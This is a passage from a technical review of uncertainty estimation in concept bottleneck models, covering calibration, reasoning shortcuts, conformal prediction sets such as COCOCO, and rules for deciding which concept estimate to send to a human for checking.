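| Method | Decisions right | Epistemic score and wrong decisions | Aleatoric score and "unknown" labels | Cost of running |
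|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 70.4% | 0.121 | 0.298 | 1× |
| CBM with dropout, 50 runs | 70.1% | 0.168 | 0.324 | 50× |
| Five separate CBMs | 71.0% | 0.189 | 0.356 | 5× |
| CREDENCE | 71.6% | 0.287 | 0.785 | 1.4× |

CREDENCE takes little compute because the five detectors share one language model. Its epistemic score was the best at finding errors, but the correlation was a modest 0.287. With the same language model, the correlation was 0.342 on film reviews, 0.267 on hate speech and only 0.071 on a dataset with 28 emotions. The study also averaged the score over all concepts and compared that average with errors in the final decision. A concept trigger requires a high score for "service" to mean that the estimate for "service" is wrong, and this comparison doesn't show whether it does.

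CREDENCE has a large advantage in the aleatoric column because only it learned from annotators' disagreement. Without the separate output, its correlation fell to 0.356, the same as for five separate CBMs. A version that learned ambiguity without annotators' disagreement reached 0.523. Builders who want this score should therefore keep every annotator's answer instead of only the majority's.

Mukherjee and colleagues then split the reviews into four groups at the median of each score and proposed a different response to each group.

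| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Proposed response | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Human review | 85.7% |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% |

### Which uncertain cases a person can settle

This routing is poorly suited to catching errors, because the system was wrong in 21.2% of the cases it would automate but in only 14.3% of those it would send for human review. Mukherjee and colleagues defend the review by arguing that people may reasonably disagree about ambiguous text even when the system gives the majority's answer. That is a good reason to review sensitive decisions, but most reviews will find no mistake.

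The examples suggest that people's time would be better spent on reviews the system is unsure about but a person could easily interpret. One review in the high-epistemic, low-aleatoric group reads "Lobster Mac & Cheese is incredible. Service was terrible." The system got the overall rating wrong, but any reader can see what the review says about the food and the service. Asking a person would help with this case, and collecting similar reviews would help with future ones. By contrast, a review in the human-review group consists of the single word "Disappointing." Nobody can tell from it whether the food or the service was bad.

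The same holds for images. A radiologist may be no more certain than the detector about a blurred X-ray, unless she has information the detector lacks, such as a second view of the knee.

Another experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues seems to contradict this. They replaced the most uncertain concept estimates with recorded true values. Choosing concepts by the aleatoric score raised accuracy on the restaurant reviews by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points for the epistemic score. However, they report replacing the top five concepts, and these reviews have only four. Both methods should then have replaced every concept and produced the same gain, so the difference is hard to interpret. A person reading an ambiguous review may also be unable to supply the recorded values.

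*Measuring What Matters* (2026) shows that the  accuracy gained from correcting concepts can depend on the source of the corrections. In its decision-support task about robots, a CBM was 84.5% accurate without corrections and 92.0% accurate after perfect correction of every uncertain concept. Expert corrections raised accuracy to 88.6% when limited to one concept per case, but to only 86.0% when they covered every uncertain concept. Corrections from a language model slightly lowered accuracy. Asking about more uncertain concepts can therefore reduce accuracy if the answers are unreliable.

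A builder can check this by giving people a sample of high-scoring cases, with the same information they would have when the system is in use, and comparing their answers with the detector's.

### Explaining uncertainty through concepts

Knowing what makes a case uncertain would also help. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method for finding visual patterns that occur in uncertain images.

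1. Monte Carlo dropout gives each image an uncertainty score.
2. A statistical model divides the images into a certain group and an uncertain group.
3. An algorithm finds recurring patterns in patches of the images, separately for each group.
4. A sensitivity analysis measures how much each pattern contributes to the uncertainty.

The patterns have no names, so a person has to look at examples and interpret them. In one case, a classifier trained on dog breeds labelled a white wolf a Samoyed. The patterns behind the label were a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those behind the uncertainty were a wolf's head, fur and legs.

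Roberts and colleagues used these patterns to separate distorted pictures from clear pictures of unfamiliar things, because a person can usually help only with the clear ones. They measured success by the area under a curve, where 100 is perfect. Across six kinds of distortion, ranking pictures by the noise-related patterns scored 88.4 on average, compared with 79.9 for total uncertainty and 78.5 for the epistemic part. A small classifier picked out the noise-related patterns in place of a person, so the experiment did not test whether people can recognise them.

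The concepts in a CBM already have names, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez propose directly calculating how much each one contributes to the decision's epistemic uncertainty. They train several detectors and measure how much their disagreement makes the final decision uncertain. They then fix one concept at its average estimate and measure again. The drop in uncertainty is that concept's share. This can show, for example, that a grade is uncertain because the detectors disagree about bone spurs, not calcification. The method can't detect a mistake that all the detectors make, because it measures only their disagreement.

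### Calibrating each concept

A builder who sets a trigger to fire whenever q_k is between 0.2 and 0.8 assumes that 0.8 means the same for every concept. The builder needs a calibration set to check this.

A reliability diagram shows how well the detector is calibrated for one concept. The builder sorts the examples into bins by q_k, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The diagram plots each bin's average q_k against the share of examples in that bin in which the concept is present. If the detector is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

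Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE_k = sum over bins of (share of examples in the bin) × |share with the concept present − average q_k|

Suppose the detector gives 100 X-rays a q_k of about 0.9 for a bone spur, and 70 of them have one. It gives another 100 X-rays a q_k of about 0.1, and 10 of them have a bone spur. The gaps between q_k and the actual fraction are 0.2 and 0. The two groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the gaps, 0.10.

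Some versions of ECE compare the detector's confidence in its answer with how often that answer is right, which can hide calibration errors for a yes-or-no concept. Suppose the concept is present in 90% of the cases where q_k is 0.8 and in 30% of the cases where q_k is 0.2. The detector answers "present" in the first group and is right 90% of the time. It answers "absent" in the second group and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is 80% in both groups, so if they are equally large, its average accuracy matches its confidence and these versions give an error of 0. The formula above compares q_k with how often the concept is present and gives an error of 0.10.

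ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so Debole and colleagues use a different measure, ECCE, for their concepts. Small samples also inflate ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated concept will have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance with 100 examples spread evenly over ten bins, and about 0.03 with 1,000 examples.

To fix a miscalibrated concept, builders can use Platt scaling. If s_k is the detector's raw score before its conversion to a probability, the new estimate is

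new q_k = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s_k + b))

The builder chooses a and b to fit the labelled examples, separately for each concept. A smaller a makes the estimates less extreme, while b moves them all up or down. The fit takes little compute, but as long as a is positive, it leaves the examples in the same order. If the detector gives higher scores to some X-rays without spurs than to some with them, it will still do so after scaling. Scaling does make the threshold more meaningful and the estimates easier to compare between concepts. The fit may also fail on data that differ from the labelled examples.

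An average ECE over all concepts can hide one badly calibrated concept. If 111 of the 112 bird concepts have an ECE of 0.01 and one has an ECE of 0.40, the average is about 0.013, even though that one concept may decide the species. Pooling all the estimates before calculating the ECE can be even more misleading, because overestimates of one concept can cancel underestimates of another. Builders should report each concept separately and look first at those that mattered most in the correction test.

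Better uncertainty scores can help even when no human intervenes. *ReCBM* (2026) uses them to decide which concept estimates to revise. Its developers deliberately made some confident estimates wrong and some uncertain ones right. They then corrected the uncertainty scores but not the concept values, and both concept and task performance improved.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A detector can give a concept the wrong meaning and still lead to the right decision. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The risk is especially high when a system learns only from final answers, with no labels for its concepts.

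*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its detector could swap the two concepts and the car would still stop every time, so training on the car's decisions does not penalize the mistake. But if a new rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights could drive into them.

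The detector may be fully confident throughout. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested a system that learned to read handwritten digits from their sums alone. The training sums fixed the meaning of 0 but left the other digits ambiguous. The table shows the system's calibration error for the sums and for the digits, which are its concepts.

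| Method | Error for sums | Error for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| With Monte Carlo dropout | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| With an ordinary ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| With BEARS | 0.09 | 0.37 |

Someone who checked only the sums would conclude that the system was well calibrated. Rescaling its confidence to match the correct sums would not reveal the problem, because the sums are already right. Platt scaling on the digits would need labelled digits, which would reveal the shortcut, but the scaling could only make the detector less confident and would not correct how it reads the digits.

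Dropout and ordinary ensembles did little because nothing pushed their members towards different meanings. BEARS trains detectors one after another and rewards each for giving right answers while disagreeing with the earlier ones about the concepts. If only one meaning of a concept leads to right answers, the detectors have to agree on it. Otherwise they can settle on different meanings, and their average becomes uncertain. In the digit test, BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0. On real driving images, it reduced the concept error from 0.84 to 0.58. That error is still large, and BEARS needs five to ten detectors.

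A single detector usually can't express this kind of uncertainty because it estimates each concept independently. Suppose a system is shown the digits 1 and 0 and told only that they differ. It should give "1 and 0" and "0 and 1" equal probability. If it independently gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1, it also gives "1 and 1" a 25% chance, even though those digits are the same.

Ordinary CBMs are less exposed because they learn from concept labels, but their task predictor is another source of error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) tested models on whether the sum of two digits was odd. The training pairs included odd–even but never even–odd. A model could get every training pair right by coding each digit as 1 if odd and 0 if even, then subtracting the second value from the first. On an even–odd pair, this gives −1 instead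 of 1.

The study measured performance with F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and run from 0 to 1. Without concept labels, a CBM scored 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on even–odd pairs. Full concept labels raised the even–odd score to 0.40. That score reached 0.97 only when the task predictor was also trained directly on the true concept values.

### Detecting shortcuts

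If the rules that link concepts to answers are known, builders can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents an algorithm that checks whether the rules allow only the intended meanings of the concepts. If they don't, it adds rules until they do. The algorithm worked in eight test domains, but the check is coNP-complete, so it could take impractically long for large sets of rules.

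Builders can train several copies of the system and compare their concepts. If the copies give the same answers but different concept values, at least one has learned the wrong meaning for a concept. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez use a related test that swaps detectors and task predictors between separately trained CBMs. On bird photographs with full concept labels, swapping lowered the accuracy of ordinary CBMs by only 0.49 percentage points. On artificial images of coloured shapes, where they gave the concept labels less weight in training, the original pairs remained almost perfect, but accuracy fell to chance after a swap.

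Neither comparison can prove that the meanings are right, because every copy might learn the same shortcut. The most direct check is to compare the detector's estimates with concept labels. Even a few labels can help. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit to rule out meanings that the final answers alone would allow. Builders already need labelled concepts for calibration, and can use the same examples to look for shortcuts. The examples should include combinations that are rare in training, such as a pedestrian at a green light, because a shortcut may only show up when one concept appears without another that usually accompanies it.

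## Building sets of plausible concept values with a guarantee

A builder can also use the same labelled examples to set the trigger's threshold. If the builder chooses limits of 0.2 and 0.8 by hand, they don't know how many wrong estimates will fall outside them. Split conformal prediction calculates the limits from the calibration set and guarantees how often the resulting set of values contains the true one.

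### One yes-or-no concept

Suppose a radiologist has recorded whether each of the 99 X-rays in the calibration set shows a bone spur. The builder chooses an error level of 10%, meaning that the set of plausible values may miss the true value in one case in ten. The method has three steps.

1. Give each of the 99 X-rays a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the detector gave to the true value. The score is 1 − q_k if there is a spur and q_k if there isn't. A confident correct estimate scores close to 0 and a confident mistake close to 1.
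2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold, t.
3. For a new X-ray, score both possible values and keep those that score t or less. "Present" stays in the set if 1 − q_k ≤ t, and "absent" stays in if q_k ≤ t.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. Adding the new X-ray's score for its true value to the 99 calibration scores makes 100 scores. If the X-rays are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true value is in the set if its score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

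With n calibration examples and an error level α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that rank is greater than n, no calibration score is high enough, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains both values. A finite threshold needs at least 9 examples for an error level of 10%, and at least 99 for 1%. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof for the concepts of a CBM.

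The table shows the sets that two different thresholds would produce.

| q_k | Set if t = 0.65 | Set if t = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Present | Present |
| 0.68 | Present | Empty |
| 0.55 | Present, absent | Empty |
| 0.20 | Absent | Absent |

### Set size as a trigger

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for two-class problems in which a prediction is accepted only if the set contains exactly one value. For a concept, the system would proceed if the set contains one value, ask a person if it contains both, and warn of an unfamiliar input if it is empty.

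The warning is unreliable with the score used here. At a threshold of 0.30, the set is empty whenever q_k is between 0.30 and 0.70, so an empty set only shows that the detector is unsure. At a threshold of 0.65, X-rays near the middle of that range get both values instead. A single threshold never produces both empty and two-value sets, and which kind it produces depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector is wrong in fewer than 10% of cases, a 10% error level will usually put the threshold below 0.5, and some sets will be empty.

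Koh and colleagues' bird detector, for example, got about 3% of concept values wrong on ordinary photographs. If its sets missed 10% of the true values, wrong estimates could account for at most 3 of those 10 percentage points, so at least 7% of the sets would have to be empty. Qian and colleagues' results show the same effect on ordinary handwritten digits. When they applied standard conformal prediction to the final labels, about 90% of the sets contained only the right label and nearly all the others were empty.

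An empty set should therefore also lead to a request. An empty set indicates an unfamiliar input only if the score measures how far the input is from known examples.

The conformal threshold also doesn't change which estimates look most doubtful. At t = 0.65, the system asks whenever q_k is between 0.35 and 0.65, which is the familiar trigger based on distance from one half. A confident mistake still gets a one-value set, so the system proceeds. But the guarantee holds for any score, so a builder can use one that detects more of the errors, such as one based on an ensemble. A better score will mean fewer requests at the same error level.

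### How often the system is wrong when it proceeds

The guarantee holds on average over all cases, but an operator mostly cares about the cases that no person checks. Suppose a calibrated detector gives 500 X-rays a q_k of about 0.8 and another 500 a q_k of about 0.5, with a threshold of 0.65. The system proceeds on the first 500 and is wrong about 100 of them. It asks a person about the other 500, whose sets contain both values and so cannot miss the true value. Across all 1,000 cases, the sets miss the true value 10% of the time, as intended, but the system is wrong in 20% of the cases it decides alone.

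Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues calculate this error rate by noting that a two-value set never misses and an empty set always does. All the other misses must fall on the one-value sets:

error rate when proceeding = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-value sets

If only a quarter of the sets contain one value and none are empty, the rate is 40%. The formula assumes the overall miss rate is exactly α. The researchers found that earlier papers used conflicting versions of it, some of which are accurate only for large calibration sets. The corrected version for a fixed calibration set also allows for the chance that the calibration set was unrepresentative.

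The 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. For any one calibration set of 99 examples, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. For a set of 999, it typically differs by about 1 point.

Builders can respond by trying several error levels on labelled data and plotting the error rate among requests where the system proceeds against the share of such requests. They can also use a method that directly controls the error rate among selected cases. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) introduced two such methods. The simpler one, InfoSP, works on a batch of new cases. If it selects 500 of 1,000 cases, it builds their sets at an error level of 5% instead of 10%. At that level, about 50 of the 1,000 sets would miss the true value, so even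 if all the misses fell on the selected cases, the error rate among them would be about 10%. A stricter level also leaves fewer one-value sets, so InfoSP uses a standard multiple-testing procedure to find the largest group that still qualifies.

InfoSP can be too cautious when few cases qualify. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the rule that would be best if the model's probabilities were exactly right, then uses calibration data to adjust for the fact that they aren't. In its example, a clinic classifies patients as healthy or sick and refers unclear cases for more tests. The method limits the expected share of errors among the patients it classifies.

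For a yes-or-no concept, their ideal rule is to proceed when the probability of the more likely value reaches a cutoff, set as low as the target for the average error allows. Suppose the target is 10%, and the detector is 99% sure about half the X-rays and 81% sure about the rest. The average probability of being right is 90%, so the system would proceed on all of them, even though it would be wrong on nearly one in five of the less certain half. This makes good use of people's time, but a builder who cannot accept an 81% chance of being right in any single case also needs a minimum probability for each case.

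Producing more one-value sets does not solve the problem by itself. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a score designed to produce more of them at the same overall coverage while keeping the average set small. This could reduce requests about a concept with several values, such as the attackers' strategy in the tag games. But the guarantee still holds only across all cases together, not separately for those with one-value sets.

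The average can also hide errors on a rare concept. Suppose 8% of X-rays show a spur and the detector confidently reports "absent" for every X-ray. The sets contain the correct value 92% of the time but miss every spur. A builder can prevent this by calculating one threshold from the calibration X-rays with a spur and another from those without. The ranking argument still works within each group. Here, the threshold for "present" would be so high that every set contained both values. The system would then ask a human about every X-ray, which is appropriate because the detector cannot find spurs.

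### Many concepts at once

A decision usually depends on several concepts, and a separate 90% guarantee for each one gives little assurance about all of them together. With 112 bird concepts and a 10% error level for each, the sets would miss about 11 true values per photograph on average, while the plain detector made only three or four mistakes per photograph.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total allowed error among the concepts. The chance that at least one set misses is at most the sum of the individual chances, so if the error levels for the 112 concepts add up to 10%, all the sets are guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time. An equal split gives each concept an error level of about 0.09%. At that level, the threshold is infinite unless there are at least 1,119 calibration examples.

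With exactly 1,119 examples, the threshold is finite but not very useful, because it equals the largest of their scores. If the detector gave a true value a probability of only 0.02 even once, the threshold is at least 0.98, and the set includes both values for every estimate between 0.02 and 0.98. A detector that is wrong 3% of the time will make about 34 mistakes on 1,119 examples, and at least one of them is likely to be very confident. The system would then ask about almost everything.

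The number of combinations also grows quickly. If ten yes-or-no concepts each have two plausible values, there are 1,024 combinations. Covering only the concepts that mattered in the correction test helps. With five concepts, each gets a 2% error allowance, and 49 calibration examples are enough for a finite threshold.

Qian and colleagues avoid splitting the budget by giving the whole list of concepts a single score. The simplest score is the sum of the distances between the detector's estimates and the true values. The set contains every combination of values whose total distance from the estimates is below the threshold. With a target error rate of 10%, these sets missed the true concepts 9.4% of the time on handwritten digits and 9.1% of the time on photographs in 100 classes. With a target of 5%, a simpler method that used the detector's uncalibrated probabilities missed them 7.3% of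 the time on the photographs.

Those datasets are easier than the bird photographs because each image has exactly one true concept, such as which digit it shows. With many separate concepts, total distance can be a poor trigger for asking a human. Suppose there are ten concepts and the threshold is 1.2. On a clear X-ray, every estimate is 0.02 away from 0 or 1, so the best combination has a total distance of 0.2. Changing any one concept raises the total to 1.16, which is still below the threshold, so the set includes both values of every concept. On a less clear X-ray, every estimate is 0.11 away from 0 or 1. The best combination has a total distance of 1.1, and changing any concept raises it to at least 1.88, so the set contains only one combination. The system would therefore ask a human about the clear X-ray but not about the less clear one.

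### COCOCO

If we know how the concepts determine the decision, we can rule out some of the combinations. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge in a method called COCOCO, short for conformality, consistency and conciseness. The method works with CBMs whose task predictor consists of fixed logical rules, and needs no retraining.

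One task uses chest X-rays with four yes-or-no concepts: fracture, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), airspace opacity, and a nodule or mass. The final label is a severity level equal to the number of these findings present. COCOCO handles an X-ray in three steps.

1. It builds a conformal set of severity levels. Suppose this set contains levels 2 and 3.
2. It builds a conformal set for each concept and combines them. Suppose fracture and pneumothorax are both "absent", while opacity and nodule each have two plausible values. There are then four combinations: neither finding, opacity only, nodule only, or both.
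3. It removes every combination that leads to a level outside the label set, and every level that no combination leads to. Only "both" gives level 2 or 3, so the other three combinations go. Level 3 goes too, because none of the four combinations contains three findings.

The revised sets contain one combination and one severity level, so the system can proceed without asking about opacity or the nodule. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that repeating the third step never changes the result, and that the step removes no more than consistency requires.

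However, the rules add no independent evidence from the X-ray. DeepProbLog, the main model tested, calculates the label probabilities by applying the rules to the same concept estimates. If the detector is confidently wrong about a concept, both sets can be wrong in the same direction, and they will be consistent with each other.

#### Conditions for the guarantee

The strongest version of the guarantee requires the true concept values to lead to the true label under the rules. If they do, the true concepts are also among the combinations that could explain the true label. Both sets then contain the truth with a probability of at least

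1 − α − β + probability that both routes miss

where α is the error level for the labels and β the error level for the concepts. The last term is the chance that neither the original set nor the one derived through the rules contains the truth. It enters because adding α and β counts those cases twice, and it was at most 0.08 in the experiments. With both error levels at 10%, the guarantee is therefore at least 80%, not 90%.

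If the rules are incomplete, the guarantee weakens in proportion. In RIVAL-10, a dataset of natural images, the chosen concepts do not distinguish dogs from horses or cars from trucks. The rules recover the right label from the right concepts 80% of the time. The lower bound on coverage for the labels is then 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 62%, before adding the last term. The measured coverage was higher, at 89%.

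Most CBMs learn their task predictor from data, so a builder cannot assume that true concepts lead to the true label. The system's accuracy in the correction test, after a person has corrected every concept, is a rough, cautious estimate of how often true concepts lead to the true label. The builder can use this estimate in place of the 80%.

#### Results

Bortolotti and colleagues compared COCOCO with an earlier method by Ramalingam and colleagues, which uses the rules to revise the labels but leaves the concept set unchanged. They set both error levels at 10% and calibrated on a fifth of the test data. The table shows results for DeepProbLog, averaged over ten training runs. Set size is the number of combinations of concept values in the set, and coverage is the share of cases in which the set contained the true combination.

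| Task | Possible combinations | Set size, earlier method | Set size, COCOCO | Coverage, earlier method | Coverage, COCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 16 | 5.30 | 2.90 | 91% | 83% |
| RIVAL-10 images | 128 | 6.33 | 5.85 | 92% | 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,024 | 75.06 | 53.49 | 90% | 83% |
| Sums of two digits | 100 | 100.00 | 12.13 | 100% | 90% |

Without conformal sets, the model's single best combination was right for only 47% of the chest X-rays and 18% of the reviews. The sets therefore represent the detector's uncertainty much more accurately. On the reviews, though, even COCOCO leaves more than 50 combinations, too many for a person to look through.

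The largest reduction was on the sums of digits, a benchmark designed to produce reasoning shortcuts. The model had learned from the sums alone, without digit labels, and its digit estimates were so poor that the earlier method's set contained all 100 pairs. COCOCO cut this to 12.13 pairs on average. But since the original set excluded nothing, the revised set is every pair of digits with a plausible sum. A sum of 10, for example, leaves nine pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. The reduction comes from arithmetic and the set of plausible sums, not from reading the digits, so a person would still have to identify them.

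The result shows an advantage of calibrating on labelled concepts. Conformal calibration compares the detector's probabilities with the true digits and widens the sets until they contain the true digit often enough, even if a reasoning shortcut has led the detector to give wrong digits high probability.

COCOCO's sets are smaller, but its concept coverage was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than the earlier method's in all four tasks. When the label set misses the true label, the revision usually removes the true concepts as well. In the chest X-ray example, if the true severity were 1, removing "opacity only" and "nodule only" would have removed the right answer and cancelled a useful request. Part of the reduction in size therefore comes from accepting more misses. A fair comparison of the two methods requires adjusting the error levels until their coverage is equal before comparing set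 sizes.

#### Limits on set size

People can consider only a few options, so a builder may prefer to fix the size of the sets and find out what coverage is possible. Ordinary conformal prediction requires choosing the error level in advance. A variant of COCOCO replaces ranks with e-values so that the choice can depend on the data.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the candidate value is the true one. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the candidate. With n calibration examples, COCOCO calculates it as

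e-value = (n + 1) × candidate's score / (sum of calibration scores + candidate's score)

A candidate's e-value is its score divided by the average of all n + 1 scores (the n calibration scores and its own). The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the candidate. True values have an average e-value of at most 1, so at most 10% of them can have an e-value of 10 or more. Removing candidates with e-values of 10 or more therefore keeps the true value at least 90% of the time.

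On the chest X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues asked for sets averaging at most 2 severity levels and 5 combinations of concepts, so a single case can exceed these limits. The revised sets averaged 1.80 levels and 3.57 combinations. They contained the true level in 91% of cases and the true combination in 89%, compared with targets of 82% and 77%. The proven minimum for the revised sets is lower than either target because it subtracts both error levels. It is 59% plus the chance that both routes miss.

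For several concepts, COCOCO averages their e-values, and the average is still at most 1 for the true combination. The guarantee therefore holds for any number of concepts without splitting the error budget. But averaging still requires many calibration examples. Suppose one of 112 concept values is clearly wrong and the other 111 e-values are close to 0. The wrong value is excluded only if the average reaches 10, which requires its e-value to be about 1,120. With n calibration examples, an e-value is always less than n + 1, so this takes at least 1,120 examples, almost the same number as before.

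COCOCO also has to list the possible combinations, which becomes impractical when there are many concepts. In the experiments it took at most 1.5 times as long to run as the plain model, but the tasks in the table had no more than seven concepts.

### Guarantees on labels and annotations

A conformal set can also contain final labels instead of concept values. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, each class has a prototype, a learned list of which concepts should be present and which absent. The score for a class is the total distance between the detector's concept estimates and the class's prototype, and the set contains every class whose score is below a calibrated threshold.

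This needs only one threshold, however many concepts there are, and the calibration examples need class labels but not concept labels. An empty set is also easier to interpret, because it means the estimates are far from every known class. The cause may be an unfamiliar object or a blurred picture that leaves many concepts in doubt. If the detector's confident estimates for an unfamiliar object match a known class, the set will contain that class and the object won't be flagged.

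The distance also shows which concepts fit badly. In the study's example with eight concepts, the total distance to the nearest class is 1.4, of which 0.5 comes from one concept with an estimate of 0.5. That concept is an obvious one to ask about. But the guarantee covers only the class, so an individual concept can be wrong even when the set contains only the right label.

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) applies conformal methods at an earlier stage, to the concept labels used for training. Experts' labels are expensive, so a language model lists typical features of each class and an object detector looks for them in the training images. A threshold on the detector's confidence determines which concepts to keep for each image.

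Li and Huai choose this threshold with conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss instead of the rate of misses. They use three losses, which measure whether the kept concepts suit the image's class better than other classes, whether they represent the full list of features for that class, and whether they differ from one another. For each loss, they find the strictest confidence threshold that satisfies

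average loss on the calibration set ≤ α − (1 − α) / n

and then use the most lenient of the three thresholds, which satisfies all three limits. If new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, the expected value of each loss stays below its limit α.

On CIFAR-10, the first loss was 0.68, below its limit of 0.7, while two existing methods scored 0.88 and 0.99. On bird photographs, the resulting CBM named the right species 75.5% of the time, compared with 74.4% and 63.4% for the same two methods. Accuracy on the hardest species rose from 20% to 25% when the researchers also pasted image patches showing rare concepts into other training images.

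This guarantee does not mean that the labels are true. None of the three losses measures whether a concept is present in the image, and keeping more concepts, even false ones, never raises any of them. In one example, the method removed the label "yellow eyes" from a bird that did not have them, but the guarantee does not ensure this.

Machine-written labels are a poor basis for calibrating a trigger. If a builder calibrates on them, the conformal sets will contain the machine's answer at the promised rate, but that answer may differ from the one a person would give. A builder can use machine labels to train the detector and have people label only the calibration set. For a few important concepts, that takes at most a few hundred examples, provided they resemble the cases the system will handle in use.

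## Deciding whether to act and which concept to ask about

An uncertain concept estimate is worth asking a human about only if the answer could change the decision. Several estimates that each look safe can still leave the decision uncertain when combined. A trigger therefore has to account for how the task predictor uses each concept, as well as how uncertain the concept is.

The conceptual safeguard, designed by Joren and colleagues, handles decisions with two outcomes, such as melanoma or no melanoma. It has a person check a concept only when the decision itself is too uncertain, and it picks the concept whose true value is likely to affect the decision most.

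### Averaging over concept values

An independently trained task predictor has learned from concepts that are either present or absent, but the detector supplies probabilities. Rounding them would discard the doubt, because 0.51 and 0.99 would both become "present". Joren and colleagues instead run the task predictor on every combination of concept values and average the results:

average output = sum over combinations of (output for the combination × probability of the combination)

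The probability of a combination is the product of q_k for every concept present and 1 − q_k for every concept absent. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, which a small task predictor can process quickly. For 112 bird concepts, the builder has to average over a random sample of combinations.

The system compares the average output with a threshold τ (tau) between 0 and 0.5. It answers "no" if the output is below τ, answers "yes" if it is above 1 − τ, and otherwise abstains. Because the output is calibrated, at least 90% of the answers the system gives alone will be right when τ is 0.1.

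Ordinary selective prediction hands over the whole case at this point. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* lists a human expert, a more powerful model and further data collection as possible next steps. A conceptual safeguard instead asks a person about one concept and recalculates the average.

### Choosing the question

Let f₁ be the average output if the person answers that concept k is present, and f₀ the average output if they answer that it is absent. Before the answer arrives, the system expects f₁ with probability q_k and f₀ with probability 1 − q_k. The current output is the weighted average of the two, so "present" would move it by (1 − q_k)(f₁ − f₀) and "absent" by −q_k(f₁ − f₀). Squaring each movement and weighting it by its probability gives the expected squared movement, which Joren and colleagues call the gain:

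gain = q_k(1 − q_k) × (f₁ − f₀)²

The first part is largest when q_k is 0.5, and the second is zero when the concept makes no difference to the decision. Because the formula multiplies them, a concept scores highly only if it is uncertain and affects the decision.

The published procedure works on a batch of cases in which the system has abstained. It calculates the gain from asking about each concept in each case, then selects the questions with the largest gains until the budget runs out. Questions can have different costs, since some concepts need a specialist. An expert can work through the list at any time, but the procedure doesn't recalculate the gains as answers come in, so the list may include a question that an earlier answer has made unnecessary.

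A large gain also doesn't guarantee that the answer will end the abstention. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the output is 0.75. Concept C has a q of 0.5 and would move the output to 0.87 or 0.63, for a gain of 0.014. Concept D has a q of 0.25 and would move the output to 0.93 if present or 0.69 if absent, for a gain of 0.011. The rule selects C, although neither answer about C would end the abstention and an answer about D would end it a quarter of the time. If the system can ask only one question per case, its builder could instead rank concepts by the chance that the answer moves the output out of the abstention range.

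### An example with two concepts

Suppose a decision depends on concepts A and B, with q_A = 0.9 and q_B = 0.6. The table shows the task predictor's output for each combination of A and B.

| A | B | Probability | Output | Probability × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Present | Absent | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.108 |
| Absent | Present | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.036 |
| Present | Present | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.513 |

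The last column adds up to 0.659, so with τ at 0.1 the system abstains. If it had rounded both concepts to "present", it would have got 0.95 and acted.

| Concept | Output if present | Output if absent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.690 | 0.380 | 0.09 × 0.310² = 0.009 |
| B | 0.915 | 0.275 | 0.24 × 0.640² = 0.098 |

The system asks about B. If B is present, the output rises to 0.915 and the system answers "yes". If B is absent, the output falls to 0.275 and the system still cannot act, so it may ask about A. If A is also absent, the output is 0.05 and the system answers "no". If A is present, the output is 0.30, and the whole case must go to a person because the system has no more concepts to ask about.

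That last outcome has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Once B is known to be absent, asking about A has only a 10% chance of settling the case, so a builder might prefer to hand over the whole case immediately.

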